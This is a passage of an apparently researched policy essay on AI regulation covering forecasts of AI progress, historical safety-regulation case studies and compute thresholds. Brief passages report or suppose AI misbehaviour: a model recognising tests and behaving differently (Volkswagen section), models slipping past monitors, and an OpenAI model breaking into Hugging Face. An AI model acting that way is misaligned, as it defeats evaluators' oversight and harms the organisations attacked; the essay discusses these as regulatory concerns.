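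The forecasters agreed more closely after seeing good evidence. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, having seen the laboratory results and each other's predictions. Their estimates of the risk fell within a much narrower range, and the median dropped from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Parry and colleagues do not separate the effect of the results from the effect of seeing other people's predictions, so some of the convergence may have been conformity. A committee could still easily copy the procedure by having its experts write down predictions before a trial and then showing them how they did.

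### How soon more capable AI will arrive

Forecasters have also underestimated progress outside biology. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of predictions about AI, including some of his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies came closest, but were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers asked when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

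Even professional AI forecasters have had to revise their views quickly. The AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to about 75 per cent.

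In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before this update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

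Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on how fast Anthropic was making progress. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their most aggressive forecast, less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at under 4 per cent. METR itself estimated the total acceleration at a factor of about 2 but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3, and its figure for AI's share was a guess.

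Other specialists remain unpersuaded. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo later that month on a podcast published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave at most a 20 per cent chance that AI will improve itself so fast that it surpasses every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, doubts that AI can keep making AI research much more productive for long if the supply of computing power stays fixed.

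If Kokotajlo is right, a rule that takes two years to write could be out of date before it takes effect, but a committee probably has time to try a rule, study the results and revise it more than once if Erdil is right. A committee cannot settle this by taking a vote among experts, but it can tie its requirements to what a model can do instead of to dates. Such requirements will take effect early if Kokotajlo is right and late if Erdil is, though they depend on good tests for those abilities. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that society needs a plan in either case.

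### Doing better than the companies

Supporters of regulation can reply that a committee only has to choose better than the companies would by themselves, even if it is wrong about the future. It might do so because a company that assesses its own model has an interest in releasing it, according to respondents to Uuk and colleagues' survey.

Todd's results complicate this reply because they suggest that company leaders foresee progress better than most outsiders. But a company that knows the right measure may still be unwilling to pay for it. Suppose a company would identify the right measure 80 per cent of the time but adopt it only half of those times. The right measure would then be in place 40 per cent of the time. If a committee chose correctly only 60 per cent of the time but got nine companies in ten to comply, the figure would be 54 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show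 how a less knowledgeable committee could still do better.

The 2023 survey gives some evidence that AI companies do less than their own staff recommend. Respondents from AI companies agreed with the proposed practices more strongly than academics or people from non-profit groups did. They supported a chief risk officer, a risk committee on the board and an internal audit team, yet Schuett and colleagues could find no public sign at the time that the leading companies had any of these. Since the respondents were chosen for their knowledge of safety and governance, they may not have spoken for their employers. A committee that required such practices would be relying on the companies' own specialists and would need no special foresight.

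The committee could lose its advantage over the companies if it revised its rules slowly. It would keep that advantage longer if the rules set a minimum and let companies substitute another measure after showing an outside assessor that the substitute worked at least as well.

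## How safety rules fared in other industries

Cars, factories, ships and aircraft have had safety rules long enough for researchers to measure what happened under them. Some rules required a specific device, some required a result, and some required companies to make their own plans. To judge a rule, it helps to ask whether anyone knew a remedy when officials wrote it, whether officials could measure the result, and whether failures were frequent and survivable enough to learn from.

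### Car safety standards

The US government has set safety standards for new cars since January 1968. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study for the federal road safety agency, estimated that safety technologies in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012.

The calculation starts from actual deaths and works backwards. Suppose 381 belted drivers died in frontal collisions in cars with air bags. Air bags cut deaths in such crashes by about 25 per cent, so without them roughly 510 drivers would have died. Seat belts cut deaths by 42 per cent, so without belts either, 879 would have died. Without energy-absorbing steering columns as well, 1,000 would have died. The three devices therefore saved 619 drivers. The percentages come from comparing cars built just before and just after each device appeared, so that better roads and hospitals don't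 inflate the result.

The total includes benefits that would have occurred without any rules, because it counts equipment that manufacturers fitted before a standard required it and some that no standard has ever required. In one set of crash records, for example, doors came open in 43 per cent of crashes involving cars built before 1956, but in only 12 per cent for 1967 and 1968 models. Manufacturers made most of that improvement in door locks themselves, and the federal standard of 1968 essentially copied the industry's own. The federal standard may have kept manufacturers from fitting worse locks later, but Kahane's method can't measure how many lives that saved.

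In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had cancelled out the gains from car safety regulation. On this theory, people who feel safer drive more dangerously, so safer cars protect their occupants but kill more pedestrians. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected the argument's assumptions, model and data. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, reran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some, but the benefits of the safety devices far outweighed it. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* notes that most tests have found some offsetting, but that they relied on aggregate figures rather than data on individual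 drivers.

Seat belt laws provide another test of Peltzman's theory. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) studied American states from 1983 to 2019 and found that deaths among vehicle occupants fell by 5 to 9 per cent where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Most of its estimates showed no rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, although a few showed one. An earlier study, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003), also found no significant support for Peltzman's theory, but concluded that belts save significantly fewer lives than the road safety agency assumed. Belts account for more than half of the lives saved in Kahane's figure for 2012, so that figure may be too high even if Peltzman was wrong.

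Some of the required devices had no measurable benefit. One of the first standards required locks to stop the front seats of two-door cars from folding forward in a crash. In 1987 the agency compared deaths and injuries in two-door cars before and after the locks were introduced, with four-door cars as a control group, and found no benefit. In simulated crashes at 26.5 miles an hour, the weight of a dummy in the back seat broke the lock or tore out the whole front seat every time. By 1987 the requirement was 19 years old, and it was still in force when Kahane wrote in 2015.

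A smaller mistake involved windscreens with a plastic lining meant to prevent cuts, which the agency permitted in 1983 but did not require. Manufacturers fitted them to more than 200,000 cars, found that they wore badly and cost a lot to replace, and dropped them after the 1987 models. Crash records showed no fewer bleeding injuries than with ordinary windscreens.

The agency combined the two approaches in its rules on air bags, first letting manufacturers choose a device and then requiring a particular one once there was evidence about which was best. In 1984 it ordered them to protect front-seat occupants automatically, starting with some 1987 models, by whatever means they chose. Many chose belts that moved into place by themselves, but these proved cumbersome and unreliable. Air bags combined with ordinary belts did better on the road, and the agency made that combination compulsory for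 all new cars from September 1997.

Even then, the agency had missed that the air bags of the early 1990s were dangerous to small children. It allowed off switches in some vehicles in 1995, changed its crash test in 1997 so that manufacturers could fit less forceful bags, and from 2003 phased in bags that stay off or inflate more gently when a child is in the seat. It could make these corrections because crashes are common enough to give researchers plenty of data. More than 20,000 occupants of cars and light trucks died in every year of Kahane's study.

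### Workplace inspections and pollution plans

Workplace safety rules have been tested in something closer to an experiment, because California's safety inspectors choose some firms in high-injury industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not chosen. According to the US Department of Labor's review of the study, injuries fell by an average of 9.5 per cent after an inspection, and the cost of injury claims by 26 per cent. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspections had caused no discernible damage to firms' survival, sales or credit ratings.

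The department rated the evidence as moderate. The researchers didn't know the full list of firms that the inspectors had sampled at random, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other features. An unmeasured difference between the groups could explain part of the result.

The study also tested the effect of inspections, not of any particular rule. California firms must follow detailed requirements, such as guards on machines, and also write and carry out their own injury prevention programme. Inspectors check both, so the drop in injuries could have come from either. The study is good evidence for inspecting firms, whichever kind of rule a legislature adopts.

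In the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals, an approach known as management-based regulation. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, isolated the effect of these laws by comparing just over 31,000 plants in states with and without them. Plants under the planning laws reduced their toxic releases more and were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste.

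One of those laws, in Massachusetts, did not require firms to follow their plans. A duty to look for savings can therefore do some good, probably because some precautions pay for themselves once a manager notices them. For example, a plant that wastes less solvent also buys less. The result is weaker evidence about precautions that only cost money, which Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to neglect. The data also came from the plants' own reports to a federal register, and a pound of one chemical can be far more harmful than a pound of another.

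### Steamboat boilers

The first American safety regulation of this kind dealt with steamboats. A document printed for Congress recorded 272 known steamboat accidents, 207 of them on the western rivers, where boats ran on light high-pressure engines. The House of Representatives discussed banning those engines in 1824. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, almost no information was available about engines and boilers, and the proposal died.

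In the 1830s the US Treasury funded experiments on why boilers burst at the Franklin Institute, a society of craftsmen and inventors in Philadelphia. The experiments pointed to ordinary causes, such as excessive pressure, low water and poor iron. They did not support another of the many theories of the time, that overheated iron turned water into an explosive gas. The institute's 1836 report came with a draft law.

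The law Congress passed in 1838 used little of the draft. It required regular inspections but did not set a pressure that boilers had to withstand or specify what inspectors had to know. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an econometric study of explosions and steamboat traffic, does not credit the 1838 law with a drop in explosions like the one that followed its successor.

Explosions continued, and seven of them killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress acted again, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia article. The new law set a pressure test and a maximum working pressure, required engineers and pilots to hold licences, and created a federal inspection service whose senior inspectors met to make further rules. It also barred officials from licensing a passenger steamer that did not comply.

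The econometric study found that the 1852 law had a dramatic effect at first, but also that boilers had been getting steadily safer per passenger-mile from the beginning, with or without a law. It suggests that federal research, which builders could use voluntarily, may have done more for safety than federal rules did.

The new service also backed at least one bad device. In *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, Bernhardt (2008) describes how the Treasury introduced the Evans safety guard, a patented device meant to prevent explosions, over the objections of working engineers. Bernhardt treats the guard as a failure.

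Congress did nothing in 1824 because it knew too little. By 1838 it had a research report and a draft law, yet it waited another 14 years to adopt specific requirements, a delay that ignorance does not explain. Steamboat explosions were frequent, easy to count and confined to one boat at a time, so they were about as easy to learn from as accidents can be with a technology that killed hundreds of people.

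### The seat-belt interlock

By the early 1970s crash researchers knew that seat belts saved lives, but most Americans didn't wear them. So the road safety agency required every 1974-model car to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts.

The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one study that the agency had funded beforehand. In that study, which used rental cars, drivers wore belts on 56 per cent of trips in cars with an interlock and on about half of trips in cars with only a buzzer and light. The difference was not significant. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own car. Another early study found that the buzzer and light made no significant difference in privately owned cars. People tolerate devices in a rented car that they will disable in one they own, so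 the rental study was a poor guide to what would happen on the road.

At first the interlock seemed to work. In a survey in six American areas, 59 per cent of drivers in 1974 models wore belts, against 28 per cent in 1973 models. But many owners disconnected the device or found ways round it, and the public hated it. In October 1974 Congress forbade the agency to require it. In a later agency survey, reported in Automotive Fleet, belt use in the 1974 models had fallen to 29.2 per cent.

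The agency replaced the interlock with a light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds. The Transportation Research Board found no empirical justification for this choice either. When researchers tried the new reminder in rental cars in 1976, 13.1 per cent of drivers wore belts, compared with 12.8 per cent of those without a reminder. The requirement was still in force in 2004.

Congress corrected the agency's mistake within about a year, but the correction stayed in force for decades. The US Code (2009) still barred the agency from even letting a manufacturer meet a safety standard with an interlock. Congress rewrote that section only in 2012 (US Code, 2013). By then most drivers wore belts, largely because states had begun to fine people who didn't. Kahane estimates that the number of lives saved each year rose from under 5,000 in 1984 to over 11,000 in 1988, mainly because of those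 laws.

The agency knew that seat belts were the remedy and could measure their use by looking through car windows. It did not know how people would react to interlocks, but could have found out by first fitting them to a few thousand private cars.

### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a fire that killed 167 people. Maintenance workers had replaced a pump's safety valve with a temporary cover. The night shift did not know this and started the pump. Gas escaped and ignited. Nearby platforms fed the fire by continuing to send oil and gas through pipelines connected to Piper Alpha.

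The British government asked a Scottish judge, Lord Cullen, to hold a public inquiry. His 1990 report found that the operator, Occidental, had a permit system meant to prevent this kind of confusion, but staff did not follow it properly. Government inspectors had visited the platform a few weeks before the disaster and missed the weakness. Cullen thought their inspections were too superficial to test how the company managed safety. The rules they enforced dealt mostly with particular equipment and arrangements, so a platform could satisfy many of them while the organisation running it was unsafe.

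Cullen recommended that each operator submit a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that its own installation is safe. The operator has to identify what could cause a major accident, show how it controls each hazard, and explain how people would survive if the controls failed. An installation may not operate unless a regulator has examined and accepted its safety case. Cullen also wanted a new regulator, because the Department of Energy had been responsible for both offshore safety and promoting oil production. The government accepted all 106 recommendations and made safety cases compulsory offshore in 1992.

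British industries on land were using the idea before Cullen proposed it for the offshore industry. Nuclear operators had been writing such arguments for their licensing authority since the years after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulations made in 1984 required something similar of large chemical plants, following accidents such as the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, which killed 28 people.

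Britain also kept prescriptive rules. In 1989, before Cullen reported, the government ordered operators to fit emergency shut-off valves to pipelines, because the harm caused by not having them was obvious. The safety case was meant to cover the hazards that a list of required equipment would miss.

It is hard to prove whether safety cases have made platforms safer. Offshore disasters are so rare that a decade without one may be luck. Cullen therefore recommended that the regulator keep a database of oil and gas leaks, which are much more common and can lead to explosions. Coglianese and Lazer would accept leaks as a stand-in for disasters, since the physics connecting a gas leak to a fire is well understood.

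A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the work was incompetent and that the people doing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed it. A company preparing a safety case has to argue that its system is safe, so it has little reason to look hard for evidence of danger unless the regulator can tell a good argument from a bad one.

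### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a performance-based code under its Building Act of 1991. The new code in effect required roofs and outer walls to keep out water that could cause damage, and left builders to decide how. Supporters expected cheaper houses and better designs. Councils checked that buildings complied, but the Act also let owners hire private certifiers instead.

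In the following decade builders put up many houses with plaster-like cladding fixed directly to the frame, flat roofs and no eaves. Water got in behind the cladding and could not drain out. Builders had also begun using untreated timber frames, which a revised standard allowed in the mid-1990s, and the frames rotted. A government-appointed group led by Don Hunn reported on the failures in 2002. In 2009 the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, with a possible range of 22,000 to 89,000, and that the cost would be about NZ$11 billion.

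This performance-based rule had no usable measure of performance. An inspector could not tell whether a new wall would still be dry in ten years, and the code set no test that would show this. By the time the owner noticed a smell or a stain, the builder had often gone out of business. Liability might have made builders careful, but owners could not recover damages from a company that no longer existed.

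The remedies were eaves to keep rain off walls, a gap behind the cladding to let water drain, and treated timber to resist rot. Earlier practice had included much of this, sometimes without anyone remembering why. People learned slowly even though leaks were frequent and no single leak endangered the whole country, because the damage stayed inside the walls for years while builders repeated the same mistake on thousands of other houses. A new Building Act in 2004 tightened the system, and officials again required treated timber in the parts of a frame most at risk.

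A committee with a rule book would probably have done better here, although a technical standard, which is also a kind of rule book, allowed the untreated timber.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate much of the work of certifying an aircraft to the manufacturer's employees. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, and the people who know a design best work for the company. This system puts into practice Hayek's point that knowledge is scattered among many people.

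In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The crashes killed 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. MCAS acted on the reading from only one sensor, although the aircraft had two.

A US House committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had made MCAS several times more powerful during development, but that key FAA officials did not know this when they assessed it. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction within about four seconds. In 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. The committee also found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had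 known of problems and failed to report them.

Engineers already knew to compare two sensors and switch the software off when they disagree. This is ordinary practice in aircraft design, and Boeing did it when it repaired the 737 MAX. The danger was harder to measure because it depended on how startled pilots would behave, but a simulator had already produced a warning. The failure was that this warning didn't reach anyone with a reason to act on it.

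After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months after the estimate. So an agency may wait too long even when it has a warning, an estimate of the risk and the power to ground a fleet.

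Congress tightened the system in December 2020 but kept delegation. Among other changes, it required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical software. Ending delegation would have meant hiring a very large number of engineers away from the industry.

### Volkswagen and the emissions test

Limits on the nitrogen oxides in car exhaust are performance-based rules, which regulators enforce through a laboratory test. The test used to follow a fixed pattern of speeds, with the car on rollers.

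Volkswagen wrote software that detected an emissions test from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved. The car ran its pollution controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where some models emitted up to 40 times the American limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen could have met the limit honestly, but doing so would have added cost or made the cars less convenient to own.

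Outsiders found the cheating almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to show that diesel cars could be clean, so it paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three of them with portable emissions-measuring equipment. In 2014 the engineers reported that two of the cars, both Volkswagens, greatly exceeded the limit on the road, although they had passed in the laboratory. Californian and federal regulators pressed Volkswagen for an explanation for more than a year before it admitted cheating in September 2015.

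American regulators should have expected something like this. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines settled government claims that about 1.3 million of their engines had devices that kept emissions low in the official test but not on the motorway. The government had banned such devices long before, but after the settlement it still relied mainly on a predictable test for cars.

Companies can also game a test without breaking the law. In 2014 the same research organisation found that modern European diesels emitted on average about seven times the legal limit on the road. Most of the manufacturers had designed their cars for the conditions of the test, such as mild temperatures and gentle acceleration, rather than using software like Volkswagen's. The European Union began adding road tests in 2017, which made both kinds of gaming harder.

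Volkswagen designed its software to recognise emissions tests and behave differently during them. Engineers in West Virginia exposed this by measuring the same car in conditions the software did not recognise as a test. An AI model that recognises a test might also change its behaviour, even if nobody intended it to.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Did anyone know a remedy when officials wrote the rule? | Could officials measure the result? | Were failures frequent and survivable enough to learn from? | What happened |
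|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car standards, from 1968 | Usually; manufacturers already used several | Yes, from crash records | Yes | Large gains, though some would have come anyway; a few useless requirements |
| Workplace inspections in California | For most common hazards | Yes, from injury claims | Yes | 9.5% fewer injuries |
| Plans to cut toxic chemicals | It varied from plant to plant | Partly; plants reported their own releases | Yes | Larger falls in releases |
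| Steamboat law of 1838 | Partly, from experiments | Yes | Yes | No clear effect |
| Steamboat law of 1852 | Largely | Yes | Yes | A sharp fall in explosions at first |
| Seat-belt interlock, 1974 models | Yes for belts; nobody knew whether drivers would accept the device | Yes | Yes | Belt use doubled, then fell; Congress banned the requirement |
| Offshore rules before Piper Alpha | Yes for much of the equipment, less for management | Poorly; disasters were rare and nobody kept a full count of leaks | Leaks were, disasters were not | 167 deaths, then safety cases |
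| New Zealand's building code | Yes | Only years later | Yes, but hidden inside walls | About 42,000 leaking homes |
| Delegated certification of the 737 MAX | Yes | Partly, in simulators | Crashes were too rare and too deadly | 346 deaths |
| Emissions limits and Volkswagen | Yes, at a cost | Yes on the road, badly in the laboratory | Yes, but the harm was spread thinly | About 11 million cars with cheating software |

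Neither prescriptive nor flexible rules were clearly better. Rules that required a specific device worked well when manufacturers or researchers had already tried it, as with door locks and boiler pressure. They worked badly when officials had only reasoned that the device ought to work, as with seat-back locks. Flexible rules worked when somebody outside the company could see the result. They failed in New Zealand, where nobody outside could see it, and at Boeing and Volkswagen, where the company controlled what the regulator saw.

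In nearly every row, somebody knew the remedy, but officials did not adopt it, companies did not want to pay for it, or nobody checked. This weakens the knowledge argument as an explanation of why regulation usually fails, but it also limits what we can learn from these cases about hazards with no known remedy. Only the steamboats of 1824 come close to that situation, and the government's most useful step there was to pay for experiments.

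Piper Alpha, the 737 MAX and Volkswagen are not a representative sample, because they are famous for going wrong, and platforms that operate safely do not get public inquiries. American passenger airlines went from 2009 to the end of 2024 without a major fatal crash while flying aircraft that manufacturers' employees had helped to certify, so one scandal does not prove that delegation is a bad system. Inquiries also benefit from hindsight. The need for a valve or a second sensor looks obvious after an accident, but beforehand it was one of many things that might have mattered. The studies of cars, inspections and chemical plants deserve more weight because the researchers did not choose their cases by outcome.

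### How far the comparison carries to AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) recommends learning from the regulation of medicines, transport and food, while accepting that AI has no perfect analogue. The comparison is closest for hazards that resemble older ones, such as theft. Companies already know how to protect model weights from ordinary thieves, just as they know how to fit door locks, so a rule could require what the better companies already do.

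AI changes much faster than any of these technologies. The road safety agency took 19 years to find that seat-back locks did nothing, but car seat design changed only gradually in that time. Monitoring a model's written reasoning became less useful within about 17 months. A regulator that waited for accident statistics, as the agency did, would be evaluating measures for models that nobody used any more. It could still go back and check whether its measures worked, as the agency did, if it used tests that take weeks.

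With so few frontier AI developers, a regulator can inspect them more easily but will find it harder to measure whether a rule works. Suppose eight developers each report 20 incidents a year, and a new rule works as well as Californian inspections did. The total would fall from 160 to about 145. But it would typically vary by about 13 a year by chance, so nobody could be confident that the rule had helped. Levine and colleagues studied 818 firms, and Bennear studied 31,000 plants. A regulator of frontier AI will instead have to learn by examining a few companies closely, as the FAA does, and like the FAA it will depend on the companies' own engineers.

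Peltzman's objection may apply more strongly to AI than it did to cars. A driver can only drive so much faster because of a seat belt, but a developer that trusts its filters may release a far more capable model than it otherwise would. If the filters are weaker than the developer believed, the public could be in more danger than it was without them.

Some of the harms people fear from AI have never happened, and this is the hardest difference from other industries to overcome. Car regulators had tens of thousands of deaths a year to study, and the engineers who examined steamboat boilers had wreckage. Offshore regulators had few disasters but could track risk by counting gas leaks, because they knew how a leak becomes an explosion. AI regulators can count jailbreaks, attempted thefts and models that slip past a monitor, but nobody yet knows how many of these it would take to cause a catastrophe.

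## Compute thresholds as a test of rules fixed in advance

Compute thresholds are one technical choice in AI law that is old enough to check against events. Since 2023, several governments have used them to decide which models to regulate. A threshold is set in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and a model comes under the rule if its training used more than that number. Deciding which models a rule covers should be easier than choosing a safety measure, so if thresholds have worked poorly, that would be a bad sign for choosing safety measures in advance.

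Lawmakers used the amount of computation as a proxy for what a model can do. A proxy can stop tracking the purpose of the rule that uses it, which the Institute for Law & AI calls "governance misspecification." This can happen to any law about technology. In 1992 Congress required digital audio recorders to limit repeated copying of music, but the law's definitions left out computers. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that an early MP3 player fell outside the law because it took its music from a computer's hard drive.

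### Why lawmakers chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives mostly practical reasons for using compute. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Developers can estimate how much compute a model will need before training starts and know the amount used before release, whereas test scores aren't available until there is a model to test. Outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, may be able to check the amount without seeing trade secrets. Large training runs are expensive, so the rule falls on the companies with the most resources.

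A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. By this estimate, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Status in December 2026 |
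|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force August 2024; duties from August 2025 | In force |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (export controls) | 10²⁶ | January 2025 | Abandoned May 2025 |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | 10²⁶ | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
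| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Signed December 2025 | Takes effect January 2027 |

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states.

No released model was known to have reached 10²⁶ operations when the executive order appeared, so the threshold was a guess about future models. The separate limit for biological models suggests that the order's drafters already knew the risk from a given amount of compute could depend on the hazard. Governor Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might turn out to be as dangerous. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

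### How compute and capability came apart

When the European Union drafted its AI Act, 90 to 99 per cent of training compute went to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. More pretraining reliably produced a better model. Developers have since found other ways to improve their models, according to an article by Epoch AI, a research group, and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter.

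Some training compute goes to reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with extra training of this kind, which Epoch AI guesses took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. On a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1 scored 77 per cent. Some of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering, but Epoch AI believes that using the same training compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. A threshold that adds up all training operations counts pretraining and reinforcement learning equally.

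Developers can also use one model to make another. In distillation, a small model learns by imitating a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Rules usually count only the small model's training, although most of what it learned came from the large one. Models can also write training material, known as synthetic data, for other models. Producing it took about a quarter of the pretraining budget for Microsoft's phi-4. The European Union counts the production of synthetic data towards its threshold, but the American executive order did not.

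After release, a developer can improve a model by giving it more time to think or connecting it to other software. Anthropic's Claude Code made an existing model a much better programmer by giving it tools, with no additional training compute, so a threshold based on training compute can't measure the improvement.

Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models that had taken different tests on a single scale, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If so, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take:

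- after one year, 10²⁶ ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵
- after two years, 10²⁶ ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴

The compute needed for the ability would fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 months. This is an average, and the requirement for some abilities may fall more slowly. Companies also keep many of their methods secret, so a developer without them would need longer to catch up. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, the requirement would fall below 10²⁵ in just over two years.

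### Frontier models under the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed the first clear evidence that frontier models had fallen below an American compute threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator relying on them would have overestimated how many models the threshold covered.

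Whether the law covers these models depends on which training it counts. California's definition includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies afterwards. If pretraining took 7 × 10²⁵ operations and reinforcement learning took another 4 × 10²⁵, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law would cover the model. Counting this later training does not seem to change the result for the Claude models. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that its figure already includes training after pretraining.

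Most of the year's Claude models therefore seem to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, but the law may still cover Anthropic. It applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold, with heavier duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million. A reply to backslashN's post points out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶. If they did, Anthropic would still need a published safety framework, but it would have no legal duty to publish a report before releasing one of the smaller models. A company that trained only models below the threshold would have neither duty, however capable its models were.

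New York's law uses the same number and will probably have the same gap. The European threshold is ten times lower, so it covers any Claude model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Kaplan wrote that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶, without saying how much less. Unlike California's law, the EU's law also lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or reach justify this.

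The gap has probably had little effect on Anthropic so far, since the company publishes safety reports on its models anyway. It matters more for a developer that would publish only if the law required it. Compute also does not explain every gap in the California law. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes how, after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. That threshold depends on what a model did and what harm followed as well as on how the developer trained it, so a better measure of size might not have helped.

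### The number should move in two directions

A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. As chips improve and budgets grow, ordinary models eventually use as much compute as exceptional ones once did. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶, with more crossing each threshold every year than the year before. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to raise their thresholds or cope with a large number of models.

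These forecasts may be too high. They rest on estimates of training compute, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that such estimates have been too high for at least one leading developer. Even so, a law could cover dozens of large, unremarkable models and at the same time miss a smaller one at the frontier.

Which way officials should move the number depends on what it is for. If the purpose is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as efficiency improves. If the purpose is to catch only the leading models, it has to rise with the size of training runs. Epoch AI put the growth in pretraining compute at four to five times a year. Starting from 10²⁶, and taking growth of 4.5 times a year, the two purposes would require these thresholds:

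| Time since the rule | To catch the same ability | To catch the leading training runs |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |

After two years, the two numbers differ by a factor of more than 700. A legislature that had not chosen between the purposes would not know whether to raise or lower its threshold.

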